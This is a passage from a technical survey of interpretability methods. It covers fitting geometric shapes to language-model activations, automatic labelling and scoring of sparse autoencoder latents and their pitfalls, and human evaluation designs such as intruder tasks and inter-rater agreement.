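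Prieto and colleagues call the directions for separate words "presence-coding" features and the directions for quantities such as a coordinate "value-coding" features. They suggest checking which kind produces a shape by asking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. This test works in small networks, but they leave the harder cases in real models to future research. The circle of months in a language model matches the text statistics, but the model may also use it to calculate which month is five months after November. A match with the text statistics therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the circle, and Karkada and colleagues expect that models do use such shapes.

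### Scoring rival shapes

Looking at a plot is a poor way to choose between a circle, a horseshoe and a few loose clusters. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replace it with a competition. The analyst expresses each candidate shape as a rule for the distance between any two concept values. On a circle, for example, 31 December is close to 1 January, and on a line the two are as far apart as possible. The method lays out ideal points with these distances and fits a linear map, with a ridge penalty, from the activations to the points. It then applies the map to held-out activations and computes the stress,

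S = Σ(p − d)² / Σd²,

where d is the ideal distance between two examples, p is the distance between their mapped activations, and the sums run over all pairs. A perfect fit has S = 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. A score of 2.27 corresponds to S = 0.10, which means that the typical error is about a third of the typical distance.

They used short prompts about three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a question such as who went first. The concept value was the date, time or duration for the right answer, and the activation came from the last token of the prompt. They compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and separate clusters at equal distances. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The last column gives the score of the best shape in a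 separate run with shuffled values.

| Concept value | Best shape | Score | Second-best shape | Score | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | circle | 2.27 | discrete circle | 2.21 | 1.00 |
| Date of a historical event | semicircle | 1.99 | logarithmic semicircle | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| Duration | logarithmic line | 2.94 | logarithmic semicircle | 2.35 | 0.51 |
| Time of day | circle | 1.21 | discrete circle | 1.14 | 0.99 |
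| Season | clusters | 6.85 | semicircle | 6.55 | 1.00 |
| Part of the day | clusters | 6.98 | circle | 6.94 | 0.96 |

The best-fitting shapes look sensible and were mostly the same across models from three families. Historical dates, which have a beginning and an end, fit a semicircle best, and word statistics would predict the same horseshoe shape. The shapes for the season and the day of the year differ even though both come from the same sentences with different questions at the end, which suggests that the model rearranges dates to suit the question. But part of that difference comes from the test itself, because the values also changed from 365 days to four seasons.

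The best shape often fits only slightly better than the others. In cross-validation, it was not reliably better than the next one to three shapes for most tasks. Tiblias and colleagues then refitted everything on 500 random resamples of the data, and nearly every best shape became statistically distinct from the rest. Resampling the same prompts shrinks the error bars without adding evidence, so this shows that a small lead is stable, not that it is important. The researchers suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once.

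The shapes also have different baseline scores. If the values are evenly spread, mapped activations scattered at random over a sphere of the best possible size, regardless of value, would have an expected score of 1.27 for the circle and 0.90 for the line. The score of 1.21 for the time of day is therefore no evidence of a circle at the end of the prompt, although the activations at the time expression itself did form a clear one. For the day of the year, the circle scored 2.27 and the line 1.85, a gap only slightly larger than the one between their baselines. Comparing each shape with its own shuffled score would be fairer, but Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the values only for the highest-scoring shape in each task.

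Two more results depend on the choice of values. When the question was whether a date fell in a warm or a cold month, six of the seven shapes had exactly the same score, because two groups fit almost any shape. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, on which a week and a month are about as far apart as a month and a few months. Tiblias and colleagues warn that their list of durations was spaced roughly logarithmically, so the fit may come from their dataset.

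Like the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the method can only rank the shapes the analyst lists. For cities around the world, a sphere scored better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface in all three models tested. This does not establish that the models represent a round Earth, because the candidates did not include a curved sheet with horseshoe-shaped cross-sections, which the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts even for a flat grid of places.

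## Writing a label and scoring it

Researchers score the label of a sparse autoencoder latent by testing how well the label predicts the latent's activity on texts the labeller has not seen. The latent comes without concept values, so they cannot check its label against an outside reference, as they can check a shape fitted to dates or cities against a calendar or an atlas.

### From activating texts to a score

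Most labels now come from language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model with an SAE attached and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, to another model, Llama 3.1 70b, and asked it for a short description of the pattern. They then gave the description and new excerpts to a scorer, which was also a language model.

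Simulation, the test from the second section, correlates predicted with true activity, here token by token. Suppose a latent labelled "disco" has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the words "She loved disco music", and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. The scorer correctly predicts activity on "disco" but also predicts it on "music", and the correlation is 0.58. The 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started used simulation to score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, according to the survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

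Detection and fuzzing use yes-or-no questions instead, which makes them at least five times cheaper. In detection, the scorer decides whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label.

The same label can score very differently on different tests. Paulo and colleagues describe one latent as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could tell that a marked "is" fits it, but only 0.43 on detection, because it is too vague about the sentences in which such verbs activate the latent. Another label, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise an address but not work out which part of it would activate the latent.

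### A detection score on ten texts

Suppose a latent is active on texts about disco. A labeller reads five of them and writes the label "music of the 1970s". A scorer then uses this label to judge ten new texts.

| Text | Latent active | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Donna Summer recorded "I Feel Love" in 1977. | yes | yes |
| "Le Freak" by Chic reached number one in 1978. | yes | yes |
| The Bee Gees wrote songs for *Saturday Night Fever*. | yes | yes |
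| "I Will Survive" was a number one in 1979. | yes | yes |
| Daft Punk revived disco in 2013 with "Get Lucky". | yes | no |
| Led Zeppelin played Madison Square Garden in 1973. | no | yes |
| The Ramones released their first album in 1976. | no | yes |
| Joni Mitchell recorded *Blue* in 1971. | no | yes |
| Whisk the eggs before adding the flour. | no | no |
| The parcel should arrive on Tuesday. | no | no |

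The scorer is right about 4 of the 5 active texts and 2 of the 5 inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two proportions, (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5. If three more sentences about eggs and parcels replaced the ones about Led Zeppelin, the Ramones and Joni Mitchell, the same label would score 0.9. The label "disco" would score 1 on either set. Including inactive texts that resemble the active ones therefore widens the gap between the two labels from 0.1 to 0.4.

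Labelling tests usually use random texts as their inactive examples. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes how the test in SAEBench, a common benchmark for sparse autoencoders, mixes activating texts with random inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues also used random texts, and they acknowledge the weakness of this choice. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random inactive text will rarely contain the word that activates the latent. The test then can't show whether the latent responds to the word everywhere or only in a certain context. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder cases by choosing inactive texts on which a latent with a similar direction is active.

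A good balanced accuracy also means less when a latent is rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one text in a thousand, and a scorer using its label correctly classifies 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. In 100,000 texts, the scorer would select 90 of the 100 active texts and 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the texts it selected would activate the latent. This percentage, called precision, is the relevant measure for anyone who wants to use the label to predict which documents will activate the latent.

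### Strong examples, weak examples and accidental clues

Labellers often read only the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling texts from the whole range of activation. From the strongest texts alone, the labelling model described one latent as representing buffers that separate or protect things. The latent also activated, more weakly, on "buff" and "Buffy", the vampire slayer. A label that also covered these words scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower label.

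The wider sample gave better labels on average, but not for every latent. For a latent about food and leftovers, the texts that activated it most strongly led to a clear label that scored 0.89 on both tests. With the wider sample, the labelling model produced a label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. An analyst would benefit from trying both samples and keeping the label that scores better on new texts from the whole activation range.

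A forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, reports a worse result. A model labeled 40 latents of Gemma 3 27B from the five texts that activated each one most strongly, and detection and fuzzing scores on the next ten texts were close to chance. One label mentioned Redbubble, an online marketplace that appeared in the top three texts, but the eighth text was about an Indian bandit. The post attributes the failure to weak activations, though texts six to fifteen are still among the strongest for a latent. With so few latents, the scoring could equally be at fault, as the post also notes.

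The way researchers assemble a test can reveal its answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents and their labels. In these tests, active texts had marks only on strongly activating tokens, about 1.9 per text, while inactive texts had about 3.6 marks at random positions. A rule given the number of marks in the inactive texts, but neither the text nor the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. Simulation tests had a similar flaw because the strongest activation was usually in the middle of the excerpt. Predicting activity only on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.732.

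Chen found no sign that the scorers counted marks, and removing the clue barely changed the average score of the one scorer tested. In excerpts cut at random positions, a scorer's correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels carried information. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when counting marks gives 0.97. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

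### Three meanings for neuron 221

Even a careful test on new texts can mislead if those texts come from the same source as the ones the labeller read. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with an early Google language model. They took the final-layer activation at the start of each sentence, a vector of 768 numbers, and called each position in the vector a neuron. They then looked for the sentences with the highest values for randomly chosen neurons.

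On 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 activated most strongly on questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, it activated most strongly on sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. On 198,085 sentences from online novels, it activated most strongly when a character took an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who used only the Quora questions could have written a convincing label about songs and confirmed it on more Quora questions.

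To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 4 of the 29 sets drawn at random. The top sentences for random directions had patterns about as often as those for neurons, in 27 of 33 sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

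Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mostly to geometry. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using its activations, so each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. Within a region, the sentences farthest along any direction tend to lie near one another, and neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. The top ten sentences will therefore share a pattern even if the direction has no meaning, and the top ten from another dataset will share a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues also allow that annotator error may have contributed.

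Some patterns did carry over. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. It did for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the question-answering data. The trend ran in the same direction in both datasets for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3% expected by chance. BERT is an old model and these neurons are not SAE latents, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But writing a label from one collection of texts and scoring it on another is an easy remedy for both neurons and latents.

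### Coffee, coffins and Cyrillic

Ronge and colleagues tested labels on Neuronpedia by hand, using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each layer. Their first latent, "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as labeled in these tests. It was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and when they strengthened the latent, it completed the sentence with coffee.

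Other labels proved inaccurate. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unsteered model continued with "coffin", but with the latent strongly suppressed, it wrote about a casket. A latent labelled as the word "Morocco" and its variations was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected other words containing "mor". A latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on a photographer's exposure settings, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from an answer about photography.

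In each of these cases, the inputs that activated the latent were consistent with the effects of steering, but neither fit the label. The latents themselves could be coherent. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, so the excerpts the labelling model read probably contained few instances of "coffin", and random inactive texts would also contain few. An analyst who tried words that look like "coffee" would have found the mistake in minutes.

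Similar latents were also hard to tell apart by their labels. Five latents in layer 18 had labels that mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to match each label, such as "Urban roast bar" for cafés and coffee culture, and measured the activation of all five latents on all fifty. Only two of the five lists activated the matching latent more than the other four. One latent, labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Three latents in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently. Another latent had a label about climate change but was active on over 96% of tokens.

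These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers picked them and did not have the resources for a representative sample. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured the rate of one kind of failure. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert a sentence from one to the other without changing any words. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and selected latents from Gemma-3-27B that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Each latent's label also had to name a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a latent was inactive on the same content in another form.

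| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The gap between English and Serbian comes partly from the selection, since every latent had already passed a test in English and Russian, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian columns doesn't have this problem. In layer 53, latents missed the Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as the Latin ones, although only the alphabet differed. Karne suggests that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training, which fits the order of the columns but hasn't been tested.

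The latents respond to more than English words. On average, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their combined active latents, against 13% for unrelated sentences. Two different labellers gave nearly the same results, and the labels mostly matched the texts they came from, so careless labelling was not the problem. The label "Olympic athletes" can fit every text that activates a latent and still lead a reader to expect activity on a Serbian text about Olympic athletes where there is none. A more general latent may sometimes activate instead, but Karne did not check for that. The coffee latent's success in German and Japanese would not have revealed the problem, because both languages are widely used online.

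### A hundred latents called "plural nouns"

A label can accurately predict when a latent is active and still fail to distinguish that latent from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined a public collection of 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The collection contained only 235 different labels, with an average length of three words. Of the latents, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

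Detection can't reveal this because it gives two latents the same score if they have the same label and are active on the same test texts, however much they differ elsewhere. In the example with ten texts, latents for disco and punk might both have the label "music of the 1970s", and each could score 0.9 against texts about eggs and parcels.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that would separate them. The scorer reads a label and two texts, one that activates only the labelled latent and one that activates only a similar latent, and rates how well each text fits the label. The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher rating. "Music of the 1970s" would score about 0.5 on pairs of disco and punk texts, while "disco" would score close to 1. McCann has not yet run this test. For each latent, it would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score.

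McCann's easier correction divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" falls to 0.009. This seems too harsh, because the result depends on how many latents someone happened to label, and sharing a label is not always a fault. Of the 106 labels that occurred more than once, 60 appeared in more than one layer, where latents might be detecting the same information as it passes along the residual stream. But the labelers did see differences. In their notes on the "plural nouns" latents, they mentioned algebra, scientific writing and several languages, and a directory that shows only the label omits these details.

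### Stricter labels, output labels and revision

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) restricts the language a model may use to write labels. A "symbol" stands for an exact string of characters, a "lexeme" for any form of a word, and a "field" for a category such as colours. The labeller can combine these and add a context. Colours in texts about politics, for example, would cover "Green Party" but not "green apple". A label for the latent that responded to coffins would need the symbol "coff", and the field "coffee" would be plainly wrong.

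On latents from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, these labels scored about as well as ordinary sentences. The labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. When the labeller was given different sample texts for the same latent, it produced exactly the same label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for those methods. Participants in a small study found these labels at least as useful for most of the latents tested.

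Boggust and colleagues see this consistency as a way to spot redundant latents. By McCann's standard, it would also produce more collisions. The right view depends on whether latents with matching labels behave alike, which cannot be determined from the labels. The short format can also mislead readers. The field "musician" describes a latent for names such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would expect the latent to be active on "guitarist" too.

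Like the neuron that adds "John", some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have little in common except that such a word is likely to follow, and its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6. To score a label for the output, they generate text with and without strengthening the latent and ask how much more probable the label becomes to a scorer who reads the changed text:

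S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | unsteered text)].

If the probability of the label rises from 0.01 to 0.04, its log probability rises by log 4, or about 1.4. Labels are compared only at equal steering strength, because strong steering can make a model repeat one word forever, which is very easy to describe. In the layer tested, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher output scores. Some latents may therefore look uninterpretable because their labels describe the inputs that activate them rather than their effects on the output.

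Labellers can also revise their first attempt. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), a language model proposes a label, then writes and tests 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. It revises the label based on the errors, up to four times. The first label for one latent was about knowledge and understanding of technology. The model later changed the label to informal French, which was what the latent responded to.

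A ranking based on seven measures put one of the revised labels first for 63.5% of 1,600 latents with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These shares are less impressive than they look, because each latent had one original label and four revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good and ranked at random. The revisions often resemble each other, which would lower that figure, but the average gain in score would still have been more informative than a count of wins. The French example is convincing because anyone can read the texts and see that the first label missed the point.

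Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also let the process end with more than one label. For another latent, "coding snippets and equations" and a label about medical research scored almost equally well. The program reported both and flagged the latent as having several meanings.

### Counting the latents without an adequate label

When a directory gives every latent a label, it is hard to see which labels are inadequate. An analyst who claims that a dictionary is interpretable should report how many latents were sampled and how many of them received no adequate label. Suppose an analyst samples 1,000 latents, finds that 150 are never active, and labels the other 850. If 510 of those labels reach the pass mark, the success rate is 60% of the labelled latents but 51% of the sample.

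Inactive latents need to be reported separately because their number depends on the texts used. In Paulo and colleagues' largest dictionary for Gemma 2 9b, 15% of latents were never active in 10 million tokens of one web collection, compared with only 1% in a collection closer to the SAE's training data. Many of the latents that were inactive in the first collection were therefore untested and should not be counted as failures.

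*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about a model of protein structure, gives most of the numbers a reader needs. Of 150 sampled latents, 141 passed a screen for how often they were active. The test was to find the one excerpt in five that did not belong, so chance accuracy was 20%. Sixty-one latents scored better than chance at the 5% level, a weak criterion that about 7 would have met by luck. The paper's own pass mark is stricter, at 50% accuracy. It also states that the sample came from the 20th to 60th percentiles of activation frequency, so the share that passed can't be generalized to the whole dictionary.

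Researchers should set the pass mark before they see the scores, and they need a baseline from the same texts. Paulo and colleagues report median detection scores of 0.74 for real labels and 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Even a clear pass is weak evidence of what the model has learned, since SAEs trained on random networks can score close to SAEs trained on real ones. It helps to sort the failures into three groups: latents with no visible pattern, latents with two competing labels, and latents whose label fits only the output. The latent for code or medical research belongs in the second group, with both labels printed next to it.

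## Asking human judges

Language models write and score most labels, so a good score shows that one model can use another model's description, not that a person could. The claim that a feature matches a human concept is partly a claim about people, and only people can show whether they recognise the grouping and whether the label leads them to expect the right things. But they can't tell by inspection whether the model uses the feature. They are also prone to seeing patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators made sense of even random directions.

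Researchers still depend on people in practice. Boggust and colleagues point out that when Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits (groups of features that work together on a task) in 2025, the labels described each feature's role only after skilled people rewrote them.

### Rating, matching and finding the intruder

The studies in the survey by Feldhus and Kopf asked people about correctness, readability, plausibility, faithfulness or the number of meanings, so the phrase "human evaluation" is vague by itself. Three common designs differ in what the judge receives and how often a guess would be right.

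| Design | What the judge receives | Task | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | examples that activate one latent | decide whether they have a clear meaning | no correct answer |
| Matching | a label and two texts | choose the text that activates the latent | 50% |
| Intruder | four activating examples and one other | find the one that doesn't belong | 20% |

The simplest method is to ask people to rate latents. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used ratings to compare gated SAEs with standard ones. Five raters judged 150 latents from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. They saw the latents in random order, wrote an explanation if they could think of one, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent was interpretable. When these answers were scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated SAEs averaged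 0.13 higher (p = 0.06), and the researchers claimed only that they were at least comparable to standard SAEs. In a follow-up, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), five raters saw examples from the whole activation range and again gave similar ratings to different types of SAE.

Ratings suit this kind of comparison because a lenient rater is lenient towards both types. They are a weak absolute measure because a "yes" means only that the rater thought of an explanation. Asking raters how confident they are doesn't help much. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe features from six image models and to rate their own confidence. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 came last when people had to point to where a feature would respond in a new image, and last in how well people's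 descriptions agreed.

A matching task has a right answer. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each read labels for 50 latents and, for each latent, chose between a text that strongly activated it and a similar text that did not activate it at all. With the best labelling method, they averaged 43.67 correct choices, or 87%. If they guessed whenever a label was no help, the labels helped in about 75% of cases, because 75% plus half of the remaining 25% is about 87%. One choice per latent is enough to estimate this average but not to judge any single label, since an annotator with a useless label would still guess correctly half the time.

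Boggust and colleagues used a harder version, in which 24 AI experts read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. One latent was active on the phrase "expected to", and its ordinary label added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant relied on that addition and wrote a near miss about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means, but it activated the latent strongly. The researchers had chosen latents whose labels were accurate, so the fault appeared only when people tried to use the label.

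The guessing rates in the table hold only if no other cue reveals the answer. In an older task for image models, people see some images that strongly activate a feature and some that barely do, then choose which of two new images belongs with the first group. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, presumably because people could still rule out images that resembled the weak ones. In the original study, accuracy was 83% for the first model and 80% for the second. Measured from these baselines, the second model does better, with a gain of about 27 points compared with about 23 for the first.

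### The intruder task in topic models

The intruder task comes from research on topic models, programs that find groups of related words, called topics, in a collection of documents. Researchers used to score these models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and showed a few topics as examples. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested the topics on people. They took a topic's five most probable words, added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked eight online workers to find the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple".

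If eight workers each guess among six words, the chance that at least four find the intruder is about 3%. This assumes that they choose independently, but people who share a vocabulary tend to make the same choice, so judges can agree without having found the topic model's grouping. For example, one topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was a genuine member of the topic.

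Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model and found that people did worst on topics from the type that usually predicted unseen documents best. This gave researchers a reason to ask people to judge topics, but they soon replaced the human judges with a formula based on how often a topic's words occur near each other in a large body of text. Early studies had found that the formula's scores correlated with human judgement.

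Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, tested whether the automated coherence formula still matched human judgment. They reviewed 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics from newer, neural topic models and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. They then ran a rating task and an intruder task with at least 15 workers per topic, having calculated that eight were too few. One neural model scored clearly highest on the formula. Its topics also did better on the intruder task, but people rated an older model's topics higher. When human scores showed no difference between models, even the best version of the formula indicated one about a fifth of the time.

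A low intruder score can mean that the judges didn't know the material. Workers knew the words in over 90% of cases for two of the models, but in only 70% for the model the formula ranked best, which tended to produce narrow, technical topics. They also struggled with topics that make sense only to someone who knows the collection. "Bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker" belong together in the property listings of the *New York Times*, as do "condolences", "mourns" and "board of directors" in its obituaries. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in each of these topics, compared with 17% expected from guessing, although the obituary topic had an average rating of 2.6 out of 3.

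### Intruders among activating texts

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the task to latents. They wanted a measure that needs no label, because a label's score depends both on how coherent the latent is and on how well someone described it. The judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the intruder activates other latents but not this one. The activating tokens are marked, and the intruder has about the same number of marks at random positions. This removes the clue that Chen found in stored fuzzing tests, though the scattered marks could still stand out when the real marks fall on neighbouring tokens.

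Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found 64% of the intruders overall, and 78% when the other four excerpts came from the top of the activation range. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

They usually worked through 10 to 20 sets of excerpts per latent, so luck matters. Suppose a judge gets 8 of 20 sets right. The probability of doing at least this well by guessing is

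P(8 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.032,

where the sum runs from k = 8 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k sets out of 20. Among 100 meaningless latents, about 3 would pass. Raising the pass mark to 10 reduces this to about 1 in 400 but rejects more latents that do have a pattern. If people can find the intruder 40% of the time for some latent, it has a 58% chance of reaching 8 and only a 24% chance of reaching 10.

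The calculation also requires 20 different sets of excerpts. If 20 people see the same five excerpts and only one is about sport, they may all choose that one, regardless of what activates the latent.

Passing the intruder test means that four excerpts share something the fifth lacks, but the judge may be wrong about what it is. Given four excerpts about coffee and one about trains, a judge who noticed drinks and a judge who noticed the letters "coff" will both pick the one about trains. An intruder that mentions tea would distinguish the two judges, because only the second would have a reason to pick it. Intruder scores, like label scores, need to be compared with scores from random directions or random networks.

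Paulo and Belrose used a variant to test whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. The judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70b, saw five excerpts that all activated the latent and had to find the one that did so at a different level. It found a weakly activating excerpt among strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time. If most latents had one meaning regardless of activation strength, both figures would be close to chance, which is 20%.

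### Agreement between judges

Language models can do the intruder task too, and the best ones rank latents much as people do. Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of 0.83 between their own scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with 0.52 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8b. The two human judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, but they scored only 40 latents, with three to five sets each, so one answer could change a score by 20 points or more. Human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. People mostly did better than the model, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the model doesn't rely on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

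Measured agreement between human and model judges depends heavily on the statistic used. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated a model's labelling and judging of 30 latents. Their individual answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. A high match rate is easy to get when most of the texts are obvious cases, and the scores determine which latents look interpretable.

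Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether the explanations of 40 latents were plausible. They agreed on 92.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.826. This implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, since (0.925 − 0.569)/(1 − 0.569) = 0.826. Their agreement is informative because neither knew the other's answers or the automatic scores.

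A similar kappa can be much weaker evidence that the categories are right if the judges didn't work independently. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted latents into categories and agreed on 84.2%, with a kappa of 0.79. Both had consulted the same suggestions from GPT-4o, so they may have agreed because of those suggestions rather than because the categories were right.

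### Who judges, and what they know

Researchers often judge their own latents, which is quick, but they have an interest in the result. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers worked together to examine 30 random latents from each SAE, so there were no separate answers to compare. They expected some errors in both directions, such as reading patterns too confidently into latents with several meanings. To reduce this kind of bias, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge of interpretability.

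Non-expert judges can miss concepts they don't know. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their documents because early participants needed too much encyclopedic knowledge, but a similar rule for song titles would leave little to judge. By contrast, *DECODE* (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose errors in automatic labelling, and used case studies rather than a controlled experiment because the task required so much background knowledge. Three experts can find unanticipated kinds of error, but they can't establish how common these are.

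Crowd workers are cheaper, but long tasks can still add to the cost. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants took an average of 25 minutes to describe just two features of an image model and predict their activity. Some workers also answer carelessly, so Colin and colleagues kept only the 377 of about 440 recruits who passed a practice round, answered four attention checks correctly and finished in a normal time.

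No judge should know which answer the researchers hope for, so the researchers should hide the method, the layer, the automatic score and the other judges' answers. It is easy to reveal some of this by accident. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report that a debugging problem made them rate one group of latents separately, so the raters knew which part of the model those latents came from.

### When an explanation persuades

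A label can make a judge see the pattern it describes. Few studies test this directly on latents, but experiments with other kinds of explanation suggest it is a concern. *HIVE* (2021) measures confirmation bias by showing people one prediction of an image classifier with its explanation and asking whether the prediction is right. It reduces the bias by showing four predictions with their explanations at once, so that people have to compare them. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants who learned to predict a classifier's output using an uninformative map of eye-catching image regions did worse than participants who had no explanation.

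Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied the explanations that language models give for their own answers. Their 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with its explanation. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation. One read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, inferred from this how the model would judge police officers, and was wrong.

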